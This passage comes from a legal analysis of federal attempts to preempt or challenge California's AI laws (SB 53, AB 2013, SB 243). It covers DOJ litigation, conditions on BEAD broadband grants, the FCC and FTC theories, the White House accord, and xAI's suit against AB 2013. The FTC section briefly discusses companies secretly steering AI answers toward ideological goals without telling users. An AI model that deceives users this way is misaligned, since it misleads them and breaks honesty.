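It is unclear whether even these count as the Task Force's work. The Justice Department did not answer when reporters asked whether the Colorado intervention was part of that work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

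In the Colorado case, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups, such as races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department reasoned that a company can prevent such disparities only by taking race and sex into account.

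This argument does not depend on a federal AI statute, but it would be little help against California's main AI laws. SB 53, AB 2013, and SB 243 do not require companies to produce equal outcomes for different groups.

No judge decided whether the department was right. Colorado's legislators were considering a replacement for the act when xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) granted the request. Under its order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the act or its replacement. Colorado cannot penalize violations that occur before the court rules on that injunction request or within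 14 days after the ruling.

The pause could therefore outlast the act xAI first sued over. Colorado's narrower replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the case was still open in late October, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned Addicting Info explainer. If the court ruled on 1 March, for example, violations in January and February would go unpunished. This benefits xAI, but it came from an agreement with Colorado.

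In Minnesota, the Justice Department only filed a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without becoming a party. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department argued that the ban goes further than federal law but took no position on whether the court should block it. Going further than federal law does not by itself make a state law invalid.

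The court then refused to block the ban while the case continued. The legislature had passed the ban with one vote against, and Minnesota began enforcing it on 1 August, five days after xAI sued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a company facing irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly." The ruling was about emergency relief, so xAI could still win the case.

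Bullock had predicted "slim pickings" for the Task Force because few federal AI regulations could preempt a state law, and a company harmed by a preempted law could sue without the government's help. He also doubted the interstate commerce argument, which raises separate constitutional questions. The record so far mostly fits his prediction, since in both known cases the department went to court after a company had already sued.

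The department created another AI task force in November 2026 with a different job. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### Broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion BEAD program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. In June 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs it, allocated about $1.86 billion to California. Two years later NTIA withdrew its approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning anything other than building networks. The December 2025 order would make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment money.

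The order does not threaten construction money, so the amount at risk in California depends on how much of its $1.86 billion the state needs for construction. Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of the national total will be non-deployment money. If the same proportion held in California, the state could lose about $920 million.

The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of federal highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The condition was clear, and it related to the purpose of the grant because young people were driving across state lines to drink. The Court added that a condition must not be so coercive that a state has no real choice.

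In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found such coercion for the first time. Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that refused to expand Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, could lose all of its Medicaid money. That money amounted to more than 10% of an average state's budget, while the highway money in *Dole* had been less than half of 1% of South Dakota's.

California would have a weak argument that the BEAD condition is coercive, meaning that it leaves California no choice. The state spends more than $300 billion a year, and its whole BEAD allocation, a one-time grant, equals only about 0.6% of that.

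The state would have a better argument that the condition is unrelated to the grant. To establish a connection, the order requires NTIA to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this connection hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, could make laying cable harder or more expensive.

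The condition may also have come too late to give states clear notice. The 2021 statute does not mention state AI laws, and California received its allocation more than two years before Trump signed the order. The administration could answer that states have no approved plans for the non-deployment money, so they would know about the condition before accepting the money. That answer is reasonable if the remaining money is a new offer, but not if Congress had already promised it to the states.

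Congress set the funding conditions in *Dole* and *NFIB*, but here the president would be adding one. Congress gave NTIA a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states, and nothing in the statute clearly lets the agency withhold a state's share over an unrelated policy. If NTIA lacks that power, a court would not have to decide whether Congress could have imposed the same condition.

A federal trial court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt in November 2025. The Department of Transportation had required states to help enforce immigration law in exchange for transportation grants. The court held that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions. Higher courts could reverse the decision.

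States would find it harder to challenge NTIA's BEAD decisions in court. Bullock explains that the BEAD statute exempts these decisions from the general law against arbitrary agency action. In suits brought under the statute, courts can overturn them only for reasons such as corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not apply when an agency acts entirely outside its powers, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock concludes that nobody knows who would win.

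The threat could influence states even if the condition is illegal, because a lawsuit might delay the money for years. It would probably work better elsewhere than in California. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who warn that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass."

### Other federal grants

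The order also tells every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice about who receives the money. These grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments, according to Bullock. Far more money could therefore be at stake than under BEAD. Most of this money is probably safe, since Congress did not design these programs to influence AI policy. But some statutes give agencies enough freedom that they might be able to refuse a grant for almost any reason.

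A state could lose one of these grants over a law that no court has found invalid. The order covers laws the Task Force has challenged and laws on the Commerce list. Even a weak lawsuit could therefore put pressure on a state before a judge rules.

States that already have such a law could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. If California signed one covering SB 53, companies would avoid most of the law's penalties during that period, because only the attorney general can sue for them. An agreement covering SB 243 would protect companies less, because injured users can sue chatbot operators themselves. Neither agreement would repeal the law it covered.

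### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

The order directs the FCC, which regulates telephone service, broadcasting and other communications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Of the tasks in the order, this one could matter most for SB 53. If the FCC validly adopted a standard with a 30-day deadline for incident reports, for example, that standard could displace California's 15-day deadline.

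The FCC would only have to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard. Any binding rule would come later, after public comment and probably a lawsuit. The FCC has 90 days to start the proceeding once Commerce publishes its list. If Commerce had published on time, the deadline would have been 9 June 2026, but the 90 days have not started unless Commerce has published the list since the spring.

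The larger obstacle is the limit on the FCC's authority. The FCC had tried to override state rules on how telephone companies accounted for aging equipment, and in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an agency has no power to preempt state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it."

Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. The agency might argue that it can regulate AI because people mostly use AI over communications networks, but the same reasoning would let it regulate online banking. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the FCC was "taking a look" at its powers. Bullock found that nearly all experts agree the Communications Act, the FCC's main statute, does not cover AI. One of them, Lawrence Spiwak, firmly supports preemption but called the attempt "a Quixotic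 exercise in futility."

Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading of the statute even harder to defend. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. They also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance, which is how the administration describes AI.

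The FCC has already lost a similar dispute that involved California. In 2017 it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It also barred states from adopting their own rules. A federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban on state rules in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), because the FCC could not override state law in an area it had no authority to regulate. California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. The Justice Department sued over it that year and dropped the case in 2021, and an appeals court refused to block the law in 2022.

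Under SB 53's clause on federal standards, California could still choose to accept a comparable FCC standard for incident reports, even if the FCC issued it only as guidance.

### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC has produced more than Commerce or the FCC. On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, it released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish it, and the public could comment until 31 July. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's federal attempts still described the statement as proposed.

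The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices but does not expressly override state law. The FTC has to get from one to the other, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users accurate answers.
2. A company deceives users if it secretly steers answers toward some other goal.
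3. A company cannot excuse the deception by pointing to a state law.
4. A state law that requires the deception conflicts with the FTC Act, so the federal law overrides it.

Ordinary AI mistakes do not count as deception under this theory, because the company did not intend them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists the kinds of steering the FTC has in mind, including changing factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

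The fourth step is right that a company could not obey both laws if a state required it to lie to its customers. But few if any state AI laws do that. Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and adjusts the rankings because a state law makes it liable for discrimination. The developer might mislead employers if it said the rankings reflected only predicted job performance, but it could avoid this by explaining the adjustment.

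The FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can prevent deception, though it says a notice "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. A prominent notice would be a nuisance, but the developer could still obey both laws. The developer would have a good argument that obeying both is impossible only if the state also prohibited the notice.

Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might instead argue that such laws are obstacles to the FTC Act's purpose, because pressure from a state could lead developers to make changes that they find hard to explain fully. This argument is better, but it would also threaten many ordinary state laws, since almost any liability gives a company a reason to change its product and keep quiet about it. Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

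The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it said "appears to coerce companies" into changing their models' output (FTC, 2026). By then, according to Stateline, Colorado had repealed the antidiscrimination provision that the federal government had attacked. The FTC also discusses the replacement law in its proposal and argues that developers might still be liable when their customers use AI to discriminate. That possible liability is a weaker basis for the FTC's theory than the original act, which directly required developers to take care to prevent discrimination.

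The theory would do little against California's main laws. SB 53 and AB 2013 require companies to tell the public more about their models, which is almost the opposite of deception. SB 243 can change a companion chatbot's answer, for instance by having it refer a user who asks about methods of suicide to a crisis line. But it would be difficult to call that a hidden goal, because the user can see the referral and the operator must publish its self-harm protocol.

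EPIC (2026) told the FTC it was wrong to suggest that companies might deceive people by complying with state AI laws. This goes slightly too far, since a company could comply with a state law and still mislead its customers about how it does so. The FTC could then act against the company for its own deceptive statements without overriding the state law.

A final policy statement would not bind courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a woman who had lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's manufacturer under Vermont law for inadequate warnings. The Food and Drug Administration had declared in 2006 that its approval of drug labels preempted such suits. The Supreme Court gave the declaration no weight, partly because the agency had not invited comment on that position, and let her verdict stand. The FTC did ask for comments, so courts might give its statement more weight, but a judge would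 still have to find that the state law conflicts with the FTC Act.

The statement could have some effect even without a court ruling. A company sued by Colorado could cite it in its defense, and companies might hesitate to adjust their models if they feared an FTC investigation. They would face pressure from both the state and federal governments. Arnold & Porter warns that the theory may create uncertainty for companies until a court tests it.

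### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

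The accord does not preempt state law because a company's promise to the president is not a statute, a treaty or a regulation made under a statute. It is also not evidence that Congress wanted a voluntary approach, and California's laws cannot be an obstacle to a purpose that Congress never adopted.

The companies can also keep these commitments while obeying California law. SB 53 does not require them to hire auditors, but it allows them to. The law makes an exception for federal contracts that conflict with it. Even if the accord counted as a federal contract, a promise to hire an auditor would not conflict with a duty to publish a safety framework.

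California could enforce part of the accord. If a large developer included the accord's promise of an outside audit in its SB 53 framework and then failed to arrange one, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the federal government no comparable penalty.

Presidents can sometimes displace state law through agreements with foreign governments. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Bill Clinton had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims through a voluntary process. The agreements had no preemption clause and Congress had not approved them, but five of the nine justices held that California's law interfered with the president's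 foreign policy.

That precedent does not help the accord, because the accord is an agreement with American companies. The Court has also read the precedent narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to follow an international court's judgment, and it described the earlier cases as mainly about settling claims with foreign countries. But if Trump agreed with China on how both countries would handle reports of AI incidents, his lawyers could argue that SB 53's reporting rule interfered with the agreement. That argument would be stronger than the one the December 2025 order gives them, but still uncertain.

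## Whether California's laws violate the Constitution

Apart from preemption, the main constitutional arguments against California's laws are that they burden interstate commerce and that they force companies to speak. The commerce argument is weak against SB 53. The speech argument is stronger, and xAI has taken a version of it to a federal appeals court in its suit against AB 2013.

### Discrimination and undue burdens

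The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States." Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has also read this clause as limiting what states can do when Congress has not acted, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly stops states from protecting local businesses against out-of-state competitors. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina cites New Jersey, which closed its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii, which gave tax breaks to liquor made from Hawaiian crops. To keep such a law, a state must prove that the law serves a legitimate purpose the state could not achieve without discriminating.

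SB 53 does not discriminate in this sense. Its thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, so a developer in Texas has the same duties as one in San Francisco. It also burdens many Californian companies, which a law meant to protect local business would be unlikely to do. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* likewise finds that none of the significant state AI laws it considers treat in-state and out-of-state firms differently.

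A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be unconstitutional if it burdens interstate commerce too much. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower already used a packing plant 31 miles away in California, and a new one would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits."

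According to Mezzina, courts applying this test look for severe burdens or far-fetched benefits. Iowa once banned the 65-foot trucks that were standard in neighboring states, so haulers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks. The state said the ban made its roads safer, but the Supreme Court found no good evidence that the longer trucks were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

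SB 53 is less disruptive because it mostly requires disclosure and reporting. A challenger could argue that its benefits are speculative, because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much a published framework reduces the risk. But the challenger would have to show that the burden is clearly excessive relative to those benefits, which is hard for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

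Perault and Ramaswamy argue that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap with "sweeping AI laws." Their argument is more convincing when applied to a law that dictates how companies build models. However, Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* finds little evidence that existing state AI laws discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. It says challengers will need concrete evidence about a particular law, not just general claims about innovation or a patchwork of state laws.

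The combined burden of many states' laws might eventually support a stronger constitutional challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) notes that the Supreme Court has left open how to treat conflicting state requirements. For now, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can obey all of them.

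### Conduct in other states

In 2018 California's voters banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. California imports most of its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. They sued, arguing that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected that rule. Many state laws affect behavior in other states, and the rule would have threatened a large number of them. The justices then split over whether the ban failed the *Pike* test:

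| Justices | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could judges weigh it against the ban's benefits? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the ban |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the ban |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the ban |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the challenge continue |

Five justices saw a substantial burden on interstate commerce and six were willing to weigh such a burden against the law's benefits, but only four held both views. As a result, both the pork ban and the *Pike* test survived. Mezzina points out that lower courts now have trouble deciding which opinion to follow. SB 53 might be easier to weigh than the pork ban because its main benefit is public safety, which courts have compared with cost before, as they did with Iowa's limits on truck length.

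The decision also leaves room to challenge a state that directly regulates conduct elsewhere. California may ban the sale of certain pork within its borders, but Mezzina thinks it would have a much weaker case if it banned a certain way of raising pigs in Iowa, even if the pork later reached California. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), an industry memo from American Innovators Network, points to a footnote in which the Court said such disputes might still test "the territorial limits of state authority." A company could also argue that a state denies it due process by punishing it for conduct that has no connection with the state.

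SB 53 is more open to this objection than California's other main AI laws. AB 2013 covers systems available to Californians and SB 243 covers chatbots offered to users in the state, but SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, with no stated geographic limit. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, objects to laws that bar a developer from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork in one state. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a model is released, and this requirement is not limited to releases in California.

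A court could avoid the question of whether SB 53 unconstitutionally regulates conduct outside California by reading the act narrowly. California's courts presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it clearly said so, a rule that the state supreme court applied in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). On that reading, a Texas developer would have to publish a transparency report only if it offered the model to Californians, much as California's pork ban applies only to pork sold in the state.

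The rule on internal use is harder to defend. Suppose a Texas company trains a model in Texas, only its Texas staff use it, and California demands a summary of the model's catastrophic risks. California's only connection with the company might be that a disaster could spread across state lines. A court might well exempt that company, but the rest of SB 53 could remain in force. Developers based in California could not make the same argument, because the state would be regulating its own companies.

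Courts once struck down some state internet laws because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Harvard Law Review argues that this reasoning is outdated because companies can now detect a user's location and change a service state by state. Mezzina gives the example of a California rule on video captions. California argued that CNN could turn on captions only for viewers in the state.

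Developers that let anyone download their models cannot do this. SB 243 could therefore be a problem for an open model if a court held its developer responsible for other people's chatbots. The problem is smaller under SB 53, which does not require a different model for California.

A recent ruling also involved similar California laws, which require large companies doing business in the state to publish information about their greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*, a federal court dismissed early on the claim that these laws regulate conduct in other states, but the companies' First Amendment claim proceeded.

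### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. If courts treated ingredient lists in the same way, many ordinary consumer laws would be in trouble. They therefore apply different tests to different kinds of compelled speech:

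| Test | What it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
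| Strict scrutiny | Political, ideological and other noncommercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its services. Judges still disagree about whether this lenient test applies only when the state is preventing deception.

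In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court considered a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. The law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. It held that the law probably violated the First Amendment, but added that it was not questioning the legality of factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

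In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to state rules requiring large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. The court found that the rules probably forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial political questions. California later agreed not to enforce the rules.

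A year later, however, in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld an Oregon law that made drug manufacturers report information about their prices. FindLaw reports that the court accepted Oregon's interests in transparency, accountability and helping buyers negotiate lower prices. According to *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from Part of the Appeal, the ruling means that a reporting requirement faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it makes a company take a political or ideological position.

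One of the three judges thought the court should have applied strict scrutiny to a duty to explain pricing strategy. The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, objecting that the Ninth Circuit had upheld the law merely because buyers knew less than sellers. That concern is fair because sellers nearly always know more than buyers, so the same reasoning could justify almost any disclosure requirement.

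### Which disclosures are most exposed

AB 2013 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their own products, such as where they got their data and when they collected it. A company may be embarrassed to admit that it used copyrighted books, but the admission is still factual. This makes the law a good candidate for review under *Zauderer*, or at worst under intermediate scrutiny.

SB 243's notice that a chatbot is AI is even easier to defend, because it is short and true and applies only where a reasonable person might be misled. The warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is more of a judgment. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most scientific bodies that had studied the chemical disagreed with the warning. SB 243's warning is milder, and few people would deny that some chatbots are bad for some children. Law360's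 *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes a suit that may show how courts treat similar warnings. In it, NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that mental health labels on social media would force platforms to act as the government's "mouthpiece."

SB 53's safety framework requirement is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A company's approach to catastrophic risk is largely a matter of judgment, unlike a model's release date, and people disagree about how serious the risk is.

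A developer could compare the frameworks to the reports in *X Corp.*, since both require a company to explain its policies using categories the state chose. But SB 53 concerns the safety of the company's own product and does not require it to take a position on hate speech or disinformation. A developer that honestly thinks the risk is tiny can write that. *Stolfi* is therefore probably the closer precedent, and California would have a reasonable chance of winning under intermediate scrutiny.

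California's climate laws may provide a closer comparison. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement to describe climate-related financial risks while it considered an appeal, but not the requirement to report emissions. When the judges heard the case in January 2026, they tested where to draw the line between standardized facts and "judgment-driven narrative," according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. Most of an SB 53 framework would count as narrative.

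### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law:

- takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment;
- compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment;
- is so vague that it denies the company due process.

xAI wanted a permanent ban on enforcing the law against it, and it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the case. Its main complaint was commercial. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." In its motion, xAI said the law would hand competitors "a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data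 Disclosure Law*.

Trade secrets can count as property under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the federal government's use and disclosure of its test data. The Supreme Court held that the company could have a claim for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted without such a promise. The court based this distinction on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

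AB 2013's dates help xAI's claim. Newsom signed the law in September 2024, but it covers systems released since January 2022, so xAI could not have known about it when assembling the data for its earliest models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that this could strengthen the claim. The timing helps much less with datasets that xAI assembled after the law passed.

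xAI also has to show that a "high-level summary" would reveal a trade secret at all. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's names only broad sources such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI has posted a similarly general summary of its own. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group that supports California in the case, argues that xAI has therefore already complied without apparent harm.

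xAI can respond that California might later reject such a general summary and demand more. This puts the state in an awkward position. If it accepts vague summaries, xAI has little to complain about, but the public learns little. If it insists on enough detail to be useful, the trade secret claim gets stronger.

### Why the judge refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied the preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He found that the company had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. This problem was predictable, because to prove that a summary would reveal a secret, xAI would have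 to describe the secret to the court, though it could ask to do so under seal.

*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives the judge's reasoning on free speech at length. He treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical information.

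xAI argued that California was really trying to influence its models' political views. It pointed to a statement about biased data, but the statement came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and the judge found nothing like it in the law itself. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models that they consider politically biased, he wrote, but consumers are entitled to do that.

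He chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, even though he thought AB 2013 might pass the easier *Zauderer* test. The Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, and AB 2013 has little to do with advertising. California still prevailed because he found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information.

California's win was narrow, since Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim later. Evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to. The ruling did not declare AB 2013 constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* warns.

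The judge was less receptive to the vagueness claim. The phrase "high-level summary" is unclear by itself, but the law follows it with a list of twelve topics. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset," but the judge noted that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. xAI also asked whether the law covers systems licensed from others, but he declined to answer because xAI had not shown that it had any.

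### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the district judge paused the rest of the case. Three appeals judges heard arguments on 18 November 2026. By 28 November they had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, including against xAI.

xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants them to apply *Zauderer*, which would be easier for the state to satisfy than the test it passed in March. California argues that the required data summaries are factual product information and help people judge a system's possible biases and limits, and that xAI still has not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

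Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and groups filed a brief supporting California. The Knight Institute, which usually litigates to protect free speech, also filed one. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its brief argues for a relaxed test when a law gives the public accurate information about commercial products. Its support is notable because most free speech groups would worry about a broad power to compel speech.

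The hardest question California faced at the hearing came from Judge Danielle Forrest, who asked where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 sets no such limit, because the twelve topics it lists are a minimum. California could offer one by promising to accept any reasonable summary that covers those topics.

*Stolfi* is a large obstacle for xAI. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel generally has to follow the court's earlier decisions, so xAI must persuade the panel that its case is more like *X Corp.* AB 2013 requires companies to disclose facts about a product, much as Oregon required them to disclose facts about drug prices, so *Stolfi* is the better match. *Stolfi* also weakens xAI's trade secret claim, because the Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected the drug companies' broad takings challenge in that case, though xAI can answer that it is challenging AB 2013 only as applied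 to itself.

xAI may be looking past the Ninth Circuit. Sokhansanj thinks that its free speech arguments seem aimed at appeals courts or even the Supreme Court, which could narrow *Zauderer* for the whole country.

### Other challenges

xAI's suit appears to be the only constitutional challenge to a California AI law in force in 2026. A federal judge had already struck down two of the state's laws on election deepfakes in August 2025. One restricted people from distributing deceptive election content, and the judge held that it violated the First Amendment. The other made large platforms remove or label such content, and he held that a federal statute protecting platforms from liability for users' posts overrode it. These rulings do not threaten SB 53 or AB 2013 much, because neither law bans content or makes a platform responsible for what its users post.

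Cases about social media could matter more for SB 243 and Adam's Law, which restrict how chatbots behave. In August 2026, in a suit brought by Meta, TikTok and Google, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block a California law on social media feeds for minors (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The judge ruled that the addictive design of the companies' feeds was not protected speech, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. In November the same companies challenged a newer law, AB 1709, which bans addictive features for minors.

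California could use the August ruling to defend time limits and break reminders, which also concern how a product holds children's attention. The ruling would be less useful for defending the rule against simulated romance, because that rule depends on what the chatbot writes. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

### What the xAI ruling could mean for other laws

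The effect of the Ninth Circuit's decision will depend more on its reasoning than on who wins.

| Possible ruling | AB 2013 | SB 53 | SB 243's notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI loses under *Zauderer* | Stays in force | Factual reports become easier to defend; frameworks remain arguable | Easier to defend |
| xAI loses under intermediate scrutiny | Stays in force, but xAI could still win with better evidence | California may need evidence that the frameworks are useful | California may need evidence that the notices are useful |
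| xAI wins under strict scrutiny | California probably cannot enforce it against xAI during the case | In serious danger | In danger, though the AI notice is easier to justify |
| xAI wins on trade secrets | California probably cannot enforce it against xAI during the case | Little effect, because developers can redact trade secrets | Little effect |
| xAI wins because the law is vague | California probably cannot enforce it against xAI during the case | Little effect | Little effect |

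Transformer reports fears that a broad win for xAI could endanger almost any disclosure law, including New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws. That could happen eventually, but Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in those states. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low."

A win for xAI would not immediately excuse other companies from AB 2013, because xAI asked for protection only for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to post their summaries unless they sued or California stopped enforcing the law. The judges could also rule only on the preliminary injunction and leave the final outcome to the district court.

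The case will not settle whether SB 53 regulates too much conduct in other states, because xAI did not raise the dormant Commerce Clause. If a court ruled against California on that ground, Congress could pass a law allowing the kind of state regulation the court had rejected. Congress could not do the same after a First Amendment ruling, because the First Amendment limits Congress too. A broad ruling for xAI could therefore also threaten the safety disclosures in the FRONTIER Act.

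## What Congress has proposed to put in place of state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block nearly all state AI laws. The main proposals of 2026 are narrower and would impose federal duties on developers. The two from November would let states keep stricter laws. None of these proposals has passed. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace most of SB 53 but leave AB 2013 and SB 243 largely intact.

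### The ten-year moratorium

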